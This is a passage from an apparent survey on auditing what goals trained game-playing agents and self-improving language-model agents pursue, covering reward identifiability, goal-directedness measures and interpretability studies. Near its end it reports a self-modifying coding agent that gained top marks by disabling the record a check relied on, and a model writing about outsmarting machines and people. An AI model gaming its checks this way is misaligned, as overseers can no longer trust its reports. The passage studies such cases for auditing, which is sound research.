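The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, all that remains is −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the change adds the same amount to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking as it was. (If episodes end, the potential of the final state has to be zero, or a term is left over.)

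Suppose γ is 0.9 and the warehouse robot's potential is 5 beside the blue crate and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the crate earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving one step later brings a penalty of 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted to the time the robot arrives. If the robot stays, it loses 0.5 at every step, and those losses, discounted the same way, also add up to 4.5. A person reading this reward function would see a large bonus for reaching the crate, yet the best policy is the same as it was without the bonus and penalties.

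The bonus for moving towards the goal cancels out only if moving away carries a penalty. Klassen's lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If each move towards the goal earns 3 extra points and moves away carry no extra penalty, going forward and back gains 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by circling for ever than by arriving. This happened in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. With a 3-point penalty for each move away, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added.

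Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from rescaling, can alter the best policy in some environment. An auditor comparing the evolved rewards of two population members may therefore find that very different reward tables lead to the same best behaviour, or that a single missing penalty changes it.

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with different kinds of data. Its framework rests on the observation that this ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate gives the same answer to the question being asked. For example, someone who only wants to predict how an agent will behave in the world where they have observed it can ignore potentials.

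Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in one world and different behaviour once that world changes. Suppose a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability, and an agent keeps pressing it. The agent might get 1 point for either door, or it might lose 8 points for the left door and get 10 for the right, which also averages 1. No behaviour in this world can show which reward the agent has. If a repair makes the button always open the left door, an agent with the first reward should keep pressing, while an agent with the second should stop because each press would lose 8 points.

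Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new world responds to actions differently from the old one, a reward inferred in the old world could have almost any value in the new one. The proof assumes that rewards depend on what an action leads to, as most rewards in games do. They also show that watching an optimal agent reveals little about rewards in places it never goes. Even a million recorded matches may therefore provide very little evidence about rewards in situations that good players avoid.

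### Agents that may be bad at getting what they want

These results assume that the agent plans well, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat an agent as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward function can then fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

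KataGo's early pass has at least three possible explanations. KataGo may be playing for the human score, it may be miscounting under the actual rules, or its goal may be to lose and its planner may always pick the worst move for that goal. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits every game KataGo has played.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as one that combines a planner that looks one step ahead with a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because each of these explanations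 can reproduce its behaviour in all of them.

Their paper is about inferring human preferences, and its result is less of a problem for auditing a trained network. An auditor can get evidence about how well the network plans by training it further, giving it more time to search, or testing its skills one at a time. For example, if KataGo passes early because it miscounts, it should stop doing so once it counts better, but if it is playing for the human score, it should keep passing early. This reasoning assumes that training makes agents better at achieving their goals, which is sensible but can't be learned from watching the agent. The result therefore refutes the claim that behaviour alone is enough to show an agent's goal, but it remains possible that behaviour combined with knowledge of how the agent was made is enough.

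### Choosing worlds that narrow the candidates

Choosing the right worlds helps a great deal if the auditor assumes the agent is competent. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. The auditor can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, then with a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

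An experimenter who could build any world could measure every reward this way. Each world can offer many choices between pairs of states at once, which halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state. With 100 states, the experimenter needs seven worlds to find the best state and seven more to find the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Seven rounds of halving locate each reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and the best, for a total of about 21 worlds.

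Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only add or remove walls on a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their program chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random and more than 5 for the best method that used a single maze.

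Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that act with some randomness. Observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors with the same reward, is usually enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. An auditor can't apply this result by pooling two members of the capture-the-flag population, because their rewards differ. The soccer agents are even less suitable, because their discount factors and reward weights both evolved.

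A more serious difficulty with applying any of these theorems to a trained network is that they assume the agent behaves optimally, or nearly so, in each new world. When someone moves a wall in a maze, a network with frozen weights applies what it learned in training instead of working out a new optimal policy, and what it learned may not suit the new maze. Agents trained in generated worlds come closer to meeting the assumption than most, but only for the kinds of changes that the generator made.

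Predicting an agent's behaviour well matters more in an audit than identifying a unique reward. Brown and Young's object ratings predicted new choices well without establishing that any one reward was correct. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise focuses on getting behaviour on new tasks right. An auditor can list plausible goals, find situations that might arise in use where those goals would lead to different behaviour, and test the agent there. The auditor can leave open the choice between rewards that would lead to the same behaviour in all such situations.

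### How many random worlds are enough?

Testing in randomly generated worlds is easier, since nobody has to think of a proxy goal first. But if one world in 1,000 separates two goals, the chance that a test of 1,000 random worlds includes none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such tests would give the auditor no evidence about which goal the agent has. The auditor needs 2,995 worlds for a 95% chance of including at least one separating world, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. If the agent follows the proxy in only half of the separating worlds, a test of 1,000 worlds will miss the problem 61% of the time. If only one world in 100,000 is a separating world, a test of that size will include none of them 99% of the time.

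Repeating a world with different co-players may not help distinguish between goals. XLand's test set had 11,746 tasks, but these came from 1,678 pairings of a world and a game. If one pairing in 1,000 separated two goals regardless of the co-players, a random set of 1,678 pairings would have a 19% chance of containing none that did. Treating the 11,746 tasks as independent would put that chance at about one in 100,000.

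An auditor who suspects a particular proxy can learn more from one world where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour than from thousands of random worlds. Random testing is still worth doing to find proxies nobody suspects, as long as the auditor reports how often failures could occur without the test detecting them. After 1,000 random worlds without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that failures occur in fewer than about 0.3% of worlds. This assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful for models that can recognise tests.

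### What other players add

The behaviour of an agent in a league depends on the other agents. An agent whose goal is to win will always play paper against an opponent that always plays rock. An observer who saw only those games might conclude that the agent's goal is to play paper.

The same confusion can arise when an agent goes for either a left flag or a right flag. In this invented example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time if the flag is unguarded and 20% if an opponent guards it.

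| Value of left and right flag to the agent | Opponent guards right | Opponent guards left | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Goes left | Goes right | No preference |
| 2 and 1 | Goes left | Goes right | Goes left |
| 5 and 1 | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left |

When the opponent is on the right, all three agents go left, so their behaviour doesn't show their preferences. Moving the opponent to the left reveals a preference for the left flag only if it is strong enough to outweigh the risk, which here means valuing that flag more than four times as highly as the right one. The weaker preference shows only when the opponent is removed. XLand's agents learned to pick the sphere that their co-player did not need, but they were never tested without the co-player.

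Cooperation brings a different problem, because agents may settle on one of several workable arrangements by an accident of training. For example, two cooks who have both learned to walk clockwise round a counter each have a good reason to continue, though anticlockwise would have worked equally well. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns against inferring rewards from one observed equilibrium. It instead requires a reward that fits all the equilibria of the original game, but finding even one of them can take an impractical amount of computing.

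An observer also can't always tell whether a player is making a mistake. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. One mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese. The mouse walking away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the right response depends on which. An observer interpreting either mouse has to model what each thinks the other is thinking, which soon becomes unmanageable.

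An auditor can also test an agent by changing its co-players, which may be easier than changing the world. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a game in which the experimenter controls one player and the other responds as well as it can. Each policy the experimenter tries acts as a new environment for the other player, whose responses narrow down what its reward could be. League agents do not always respond this well. AlphaStar, for example, rarely scouted, so it could hardly have adjusted to an opponent whose plan it had not seen. When such an agent fails to respond to a new co-player, the auditor must again ask whether it lacks a skill or has a different goal.

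### Putting a number on a goal

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to a mouse and its cheese can compare candidate goals for any agent, in four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a candidate goal, written as a function that scores outcomes.
2. For every level of competence, construct the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level at which this policy best predicts what the agent does.
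4. Subtract the score of someone who predicts by guessing at random.

Considering every level of competence means the agent must pursue the goal consistently, but not necessarily well. Doubling all the values in the candidate goal does not change the result.

An invented capture-the-flag agent attacks nine times in ten, both in a close match and with a five-flag lead. Three candidates for its goal are winning and the reward tables of the invented agents A and B. In the close match, attacking is the better choice under all three, and each candidate scores 0.37. Their scores differ once the decision with the five-flag lead is added.

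| Candidate goal | Gain from attacking in a close match | Gain from attacking when five flags ahead | Score for both decisions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Positive | 0 | 0.37 |
| A's table | 2.9 | −0.4 | 0.25 |
| B's table | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.73 |

B's table is clearly the best of the three, but a fourth candidate, attacking for its own sake, would score 0.74, which is almost as high even though the goal is quite different. The measure ranks only the candidates people have thought of, in the situations they have included. Adding a situation in which attacking earns nothing under B's table would separate the two goals.

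MacDermott and colleagues also describe a version that searches a class of goals represented by a neural network. In their experiment, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the agent's score for the actual reward fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score from the search stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its path better. An auditor could easily conclude that the agent had a proxy goal, when it was only taking the shortest route to its reward.

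One of their theorems implies that, in capture the flag, a high score for captures is no evidence that an agent values captures for themselves. Under the theorem, if an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate result, the agent must score at least as highly for some goal concerning the intermediate result as for any goal concerning the outcome. Players affect who wins only through the number of captures on each side, so even an agent that cares only about winning will score at least as highly for some goal about captures as for winning.

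Recordings are also not enough to calculate the measure, because it requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. Developers of game-playing agents can do this because they own the simulator, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in complex environments, and their experiments used a grid of 40 squares. For a population-trained agent, the auditor would also have to hold the co-players fixed and treat them as part of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this leaves out how the players influence one another. The resulting score would describe the agent only when it plays with those co-players, so the auditor would need to repeat the calculation with others and check whether the same goal still scored highest.

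They also raise the problem that further conditions can be added to any goal without end. For example, "win the match by a wide margin" is a different goal from "win the match". Like their general objection to measuring goals, this matters less when comparing two goals that the auditor has specified in advance and can tell apart with a test.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with weak skills more directly, with a measure where 1 means an agent fully uses its skills. For a capture-the-flag agent, an evaluator would test navigation, tagging and carrying separately, and work out the best result an agent with those skills could achieve. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated what the agent can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* goes further and judges behaviour against what the agent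 believes about its surroundings, so a sensible action based on a false belief does not count against the agent.

All these measures can miss a goal that involves something nobody recorded. If the data lists only flags and players, an agent whose goal involves red pillars will appear to be aimless or mediocre at carrying flags. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to identify which features of the world a network's goal involves if they could reverse-engineer the algorithm it has learned.

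## Can looking inside the network show which goal an agent has?

Researchers have reverse-engineered parts of several game-playing networks. In the best cases, they found a target or plan inside the network, changed it, and saw the agent go somewhere else. This is stronger evidence than a recording of the agent's games, but it usually shows where the agent is heading and only sometimes shows why.

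### From reading a fact to showing that the network uses it

Suppose the network of the exit-seeking warehouse robot has two units. Unit c is +1 when the crate is on the robot's left and −1 when it is on the right. Unit e does the same for the exit. The robot turns left if this score is positive and right if it is negative:

score = 0 × c + 3 × e

An activation probe trained on these units can always identify which side the crate is on, because c encodes it. But c has no effect on where the robot goes, and two kinds of experiment would show this.

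Ablation removes a piece of the network's activity, usually by setting it to zero. Setting c to zero doesn't change the score, but setting e to zero leaves the robot with no preference. Activation patching replaces a piece of activity with its value from another situation. When the crate and the exit are both on the left, the score is 3. If the auditor copies in c from a room with the crate on the right, the score stays at 3. Copying in e from a room with the exit on the right changes the score to −3, and the robot turns right.

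The choice of rooms also matters, because in the training rooms the crate always stands beside the exit. There c and e are always equal, so a probe for the crate might be reading e instead. If it is, an auditor who edited the activity it reads would see the robot turn and wrongly conclude that the robot follows the crate.

If a network keeps several copies of a fact, removing one may not change its behaviour, even though the network relies on that fact. A large enough edit can disrupt almost any network, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence unless the auditor predicted it and random edits of the same size don't cause it.

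### The maze network: cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In other mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of these mazes. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or to the decision square. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed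 for the number of steps between them. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would ignore straight-line distance, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to trigger the pursuit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

The researchers then inspected the network's activity about halfway through, where it forms 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They found 11 channels with activity that followed the cheese when they moved it.

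To test whether the network uses these channels, they patched in activity from other mazes. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent largely through the cheese's position, but they must also carry something else, because the action sometimes changed even when the position was the same.

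The researchers next tried to redirect the agent. They picked a target square and set the matching number in a single channel to a high value, which changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent often went to the target region and ignored the real cheese, but in some mazes the edit failed to redirect it.

They measured success with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct path to the target. For example, a three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even the higher score means limited control, because an agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, though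 it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to target. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

Another edit used the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

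Of all these studies, this one comes closest to finding a goal. The 11 channels encode the location of something the agent often pursues, and changing the encoded location changes where the agent goes. But subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed how the network represents the maze rather than its goals. A probe on the later layers could help settle this. If the probe could still decode the cheese's position after the subtraction, that would mean the network still represented the cheese but the agent no longer pursued it.

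### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Several studies have examined agents that use a type of network called DRC and learned the game by trial and error on generated levels. The network processes each observation several times before the agent acts, but nobody programmed it to plan.

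Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, if it did either. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when one turned out to be blocked. The probes also predicted the agent's later moves better when the researchers first made it stand still for five steps, possibly because it used the time to improve its plan.

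The researchers then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 90–99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random patterns of similar size. For a box's route, the ranges were 56–81% and 4–32%.

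In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. The table compares how well each probe read a fact with how often editing that fact changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

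| Fact | Probe's F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target will get a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the network's representation of either one rarely made a difference. An auditor who relied on probes alone might have concluded that the agent first chooses a box and then works out where to push it.

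The planned box moves clearly influence the agent, but edits to them often failed when the new move would have trapped a box. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. We would expect this if the plan served the further goal of solving the level. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the edits failed because they changed only one square and left contradictory information in the others. They also looked for a value that the network assigns to each plan and did not find one.

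*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found the plan without probes. It showed that individual channels hold planned moves in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also traced part of the planning process in the network's weights. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, while obstacles create negative activity that spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

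If this explanation is right, the network does not compare path lengths, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per step and its reward therefore favours short routes. It usually takes the shorter path only because that path is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

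"Take the first path that connects" is therefore a proxy for "take the shortest path". The researchers found this by creating a situation inside the network that distinguishes the two rules, instead of building a world that does. They conclude that the agent plans towards a learned objective that differs harmlessly from its reward. The evidence that the agent plans is very good, but the evidence about its objective is weaker, because this test used one level and a memory state that the network might never reach by itself.

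### What self-play chess networks know and plan

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by self-play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts, from simple pawn formations to an overall judgement of the position. They probed each part of the network at many points in training. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal activity than from the board it received as input, so the network had computed something relevant to them.

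McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value function from these concepts. Early in training, the number and worth of the pieces mattered most. King safety and mobility became important much later. AlphaZero was rewarded for winning throughout, and these changes fit a player that is getting better at judging who will win, though an auditor might read them as a change in what it pursued. The researchers say explicitly that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They found that AlphaZero had knowledge of these concepts, but did not test whether it had a plan or a goal.

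Researchers have found plans in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a network with a search program that tries out moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again.

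The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They took the replacement activity from a slightly altered board, such as one with an extra piece, where the original solution no longer worked as well. In one layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had a much smaller effect.

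They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting it to zero greatly reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Leela's network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues looked only at the best line of play in unusually complex positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can consider several lines and look ahead up to seven moves, depending on the position. These findings don't show which goal the network has, because a network that aims to win and one that aims to capture as many pieces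 as possible would both need to look ahead.

A network's plan does not always determine its move, even when the plan works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where the network ranked the correct move first at some layer but finally chose another. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, and in 97% of them its value function rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one. The later layers had replaced bold moves, often sacrifices, with quiet ones. When the researchers edited a late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

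An auditor could describe this as a proxy goal of playing safe or as a mistaken habit in a network whose goal is to win. Sandmann and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Caution is sensible in most games, and training would have favoured the correct move in nearly all of these puzzles if they had come up. An auditor who had found only the look-ahead would have expected Leela to play the winning move.

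### Is an editable target better evidence than behaviour?

Researchers can edit a network's memory to create situations that no world provides. In Sokoban, for example, they could write in two half-finished plans of chosen lengths and see which one the network completed. Looking inside also reduces the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, where any reward fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. An auditor who can see how the network makes plans can rule out some of those planners. The explanation of the Sokoban network also held outside its training conditions. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 grids, and the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the weights that extend paths.

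An edit that redirects an agent as predicted is therefore better evidence than either the same number of ordinary test episodes or a probe result alone. DeepMind reported only probe results from inside its capture-the-flag agents, but an auditor could go further. The auditor could switch on the unit that tracks whether the agent's teammate holds the flag when nobody holds it, then watch whether the agent escorts its teammate or looks for opponents to tag.

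Finding one goal inside a network does not rule out others. An auditor who had found only the channels that track the cheese in the maze network might have concluded that it only seeks cheese, although it also heads for the corner. The auditor also needs to know when the agent pursues each goal. Mini and colleagues learned that mainly from behaviour, so looking inside the network works best alongside behavioural tests.

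Researchers also tend to find only the concepts they look for. The AlphaZero probes started from a list of human concepts, and a person picked out the cheese channels by eye. Both methods would miss a goal involving red pillars if nobody thought of pillars. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method that extracts concepts from AlphaZero without a list and keeps only those it can teach to another AI agent. This could suggest candidates that no auditor would have thought of, but the auditor would still have to edit the network to find out whether the agent pursues any of them. In the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels remain unlabelled, and small changes to an obstacle sometimes alter the agent's plan for no apparent reason.

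The networks are also small and unusually convenient to study. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, the maze network 3.5 million and Leela's 109 million. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. All three networks see the whole board, and some of their internal activity corresponds to places on it, so researchers can read parts of them almost like a map. Capture-the-flag and XLand agents have to remember what is out of view, and their networks may contain no such map.

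### From one network to a population

A population contains many networks, and what an auditor finds in one may not hold for another. It is more likely to hold if different networks develop the same internal features and mechanisms, a hypothesis known as universality.

The Sokoban work supports a limited version of this. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and path-extending weights in all of them. An automatic method labelled between 28 and 38 planning channels per network. But the researchers had to label each network separately, because a channel that represents "push right" in one may do something else in another. The five networks also shared a design, a reward and a set of levels, and members of a league or population may not share these.

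Studies of chess networks give similar but weaker support. McGrath and colleagues found that concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run of AlphaZero. Sandmann and colleagues saw other Leela networks abandon correct moves too, but tested the cause in only one network.

Small differences in training can change how maze agents behave. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of 13 agents, including the one they had examined. The agents' training differed in the size of the region where cheese could appear. All 13 were less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner. But the effect of straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square disappeared in three agents and was slightly reversed in another. The comparison covered only behaviour, so it does not show whether the same channels track cheese in each network.

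In population-based training, unlike in separate runs, one agent can copy another's weights. These include the channels, so an edit that works on the parent should at first work on the copy, though further training could gradually change that. AlphaStar's exploiters are a harder case because some repeatedly return to the human-imitating network and learn again from there. An auditor could apply the same edit to every member, which would take much less work than analysing each network from the beginning, and then examine in detail only those that respond differently.

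Studies of single agents during training suggest that some mechanisms last. In the Sokoban network, the mechanism that makes competing paths suppress each other was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps and kept the same form to the end. But that agent's reward never changed. In a population with evolving rewards, a planning mechanism could survive many rounds of copying while the agent's goal changes. An auditor who found the same planning channels in a parent and its descendant could conclude that both plan in the same way, but would have to edit the targets in each network to find out whether they still pursue the same goal.

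## Do these checks carry over to language-model agents trained by self-play?

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with methods similar to those used on game-playing agents. A language model first learns to predict human text, so it starts this training with knowledge and habits that did not come from any game. An auditor can ask such an agent what it is trying to do and read the reasoning it writes before it acts. The agent may also realize that it is being tested.

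### Games against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. At each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move. The rules of the game determine the reward, which comes only at the end: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

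Some games favour one side, so the program keeps a running average b of the results for each role and trains on the difference:

advantage = result − b

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, subtracting these averages makes a win count for 0.6 when the model moves first and 1.4 when it moves second. Without this correction, models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left the space for it empty. The researchers worried about the effect on the models' abilities. It should also worry an auditor, because self-play that rewards only winning does not directly reward a model for writing out its reasoning or keeping it readable.

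SPIRAL's tests measured skill. After practising only games, one small model improved its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. The researchers also found examples of the model using habits from the games in mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time.

If habits of reasoning can carry over, perhaps aims can too. In all three games, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so "get as many points as possible" and "finish ahead of the other player" call for the same moves. The two aims call for different moves only where both sides can gain. Suppose a negotiation offers one deal worth 3 points to each side, and another worth 2 points to the model and −2 to its partner. A model that aims for points should take the first deal, and one that aims to finish ahead should take the second. An auditor would also have to give this choice to a copy saved before self-play,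 since the model could have learned to be competitive from human text.

### Setting its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own exercises. As the proposer, the model writes, for example, a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it has to work out a missing piece, such as the output. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, which the computer checks. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

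reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver completes at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and a task solved four times gets 0.5.

A persuasive wrong answer can't fool the computer's check, which removes one common source of unintended goals. The proposer's reward is easier to exploit. It is meant to reflect how much the solver could learn, but if the proposer wrote a program that thoroughly scrambles its input and prints 0 or 1, the solver would guess correctly about half the time, and the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a task that teaches nothing. Like XLand's task filter, the reward gives no credit for a task that the solver always fails because it is following a proxy.

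Training with this method raised the average mathematics score of one model with 7 billion weights by 15.2 percentage points. But the researchers reported that a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". In their published example, the model is designing a puzzle and describes the aim as outsmarting both machines and people. They present this behavior as a reason to work on safer training.

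This is weak evidence of a hostile goal. The proposer gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so trying to outsmart a machine is close to what it is rewarded for, and the dramatic wording could come from human text. An auditor could delete the passage, let the model continue, and see whether it sets different puzzles. If it doesn't, the passage probably had little influence on what the model did.

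### Rewriting its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that resembles population-based training, except that the weights never change. Each agent is a fixed language model plus the code that gives it tools and a way of working. The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
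2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system scores the new agent on coding problems and archives it if it can still edit code.

The selection criterion is the score on a coding benchmark. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. Weak agents stay in the archive, and the best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their parents.

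An auditor can read every change these agents make and trace it to the agent that made it, which nobody can do with changes to a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they did find agents that raised their score without doing the task. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, one agent got top marks by disabling the record that the check relied on.

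That agent met the selection criterion but not the designers' intention, so the measure is at least partly at fault. It is harder to tell whether the underlying model was aiming for the score, because it might have misunderstood what the record was for. To test this, an auditor could tell the model plainly what the record does and offer it a choice between two edits that raise the score equally, one that fixes the problem and one that disables the record.

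An audit of such an agent also covers only one combination of code and model. When the researchers ran the evolved code with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% when the same model ran with the original code. The evolved code can therefore be reused with a new model, which may use the same tools to pursue different goals.

Later systems change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, so an auditor would need a history of that procedure as well as of the agents. Foundation Model Self-Play, a 2025 system cited by Liu and colleagues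 in the SPIRAL paper, is closer to a league. Its language models write and improve programs that play on their behalf, so an auditor could at least read those programs.

### Practising in generated worlds

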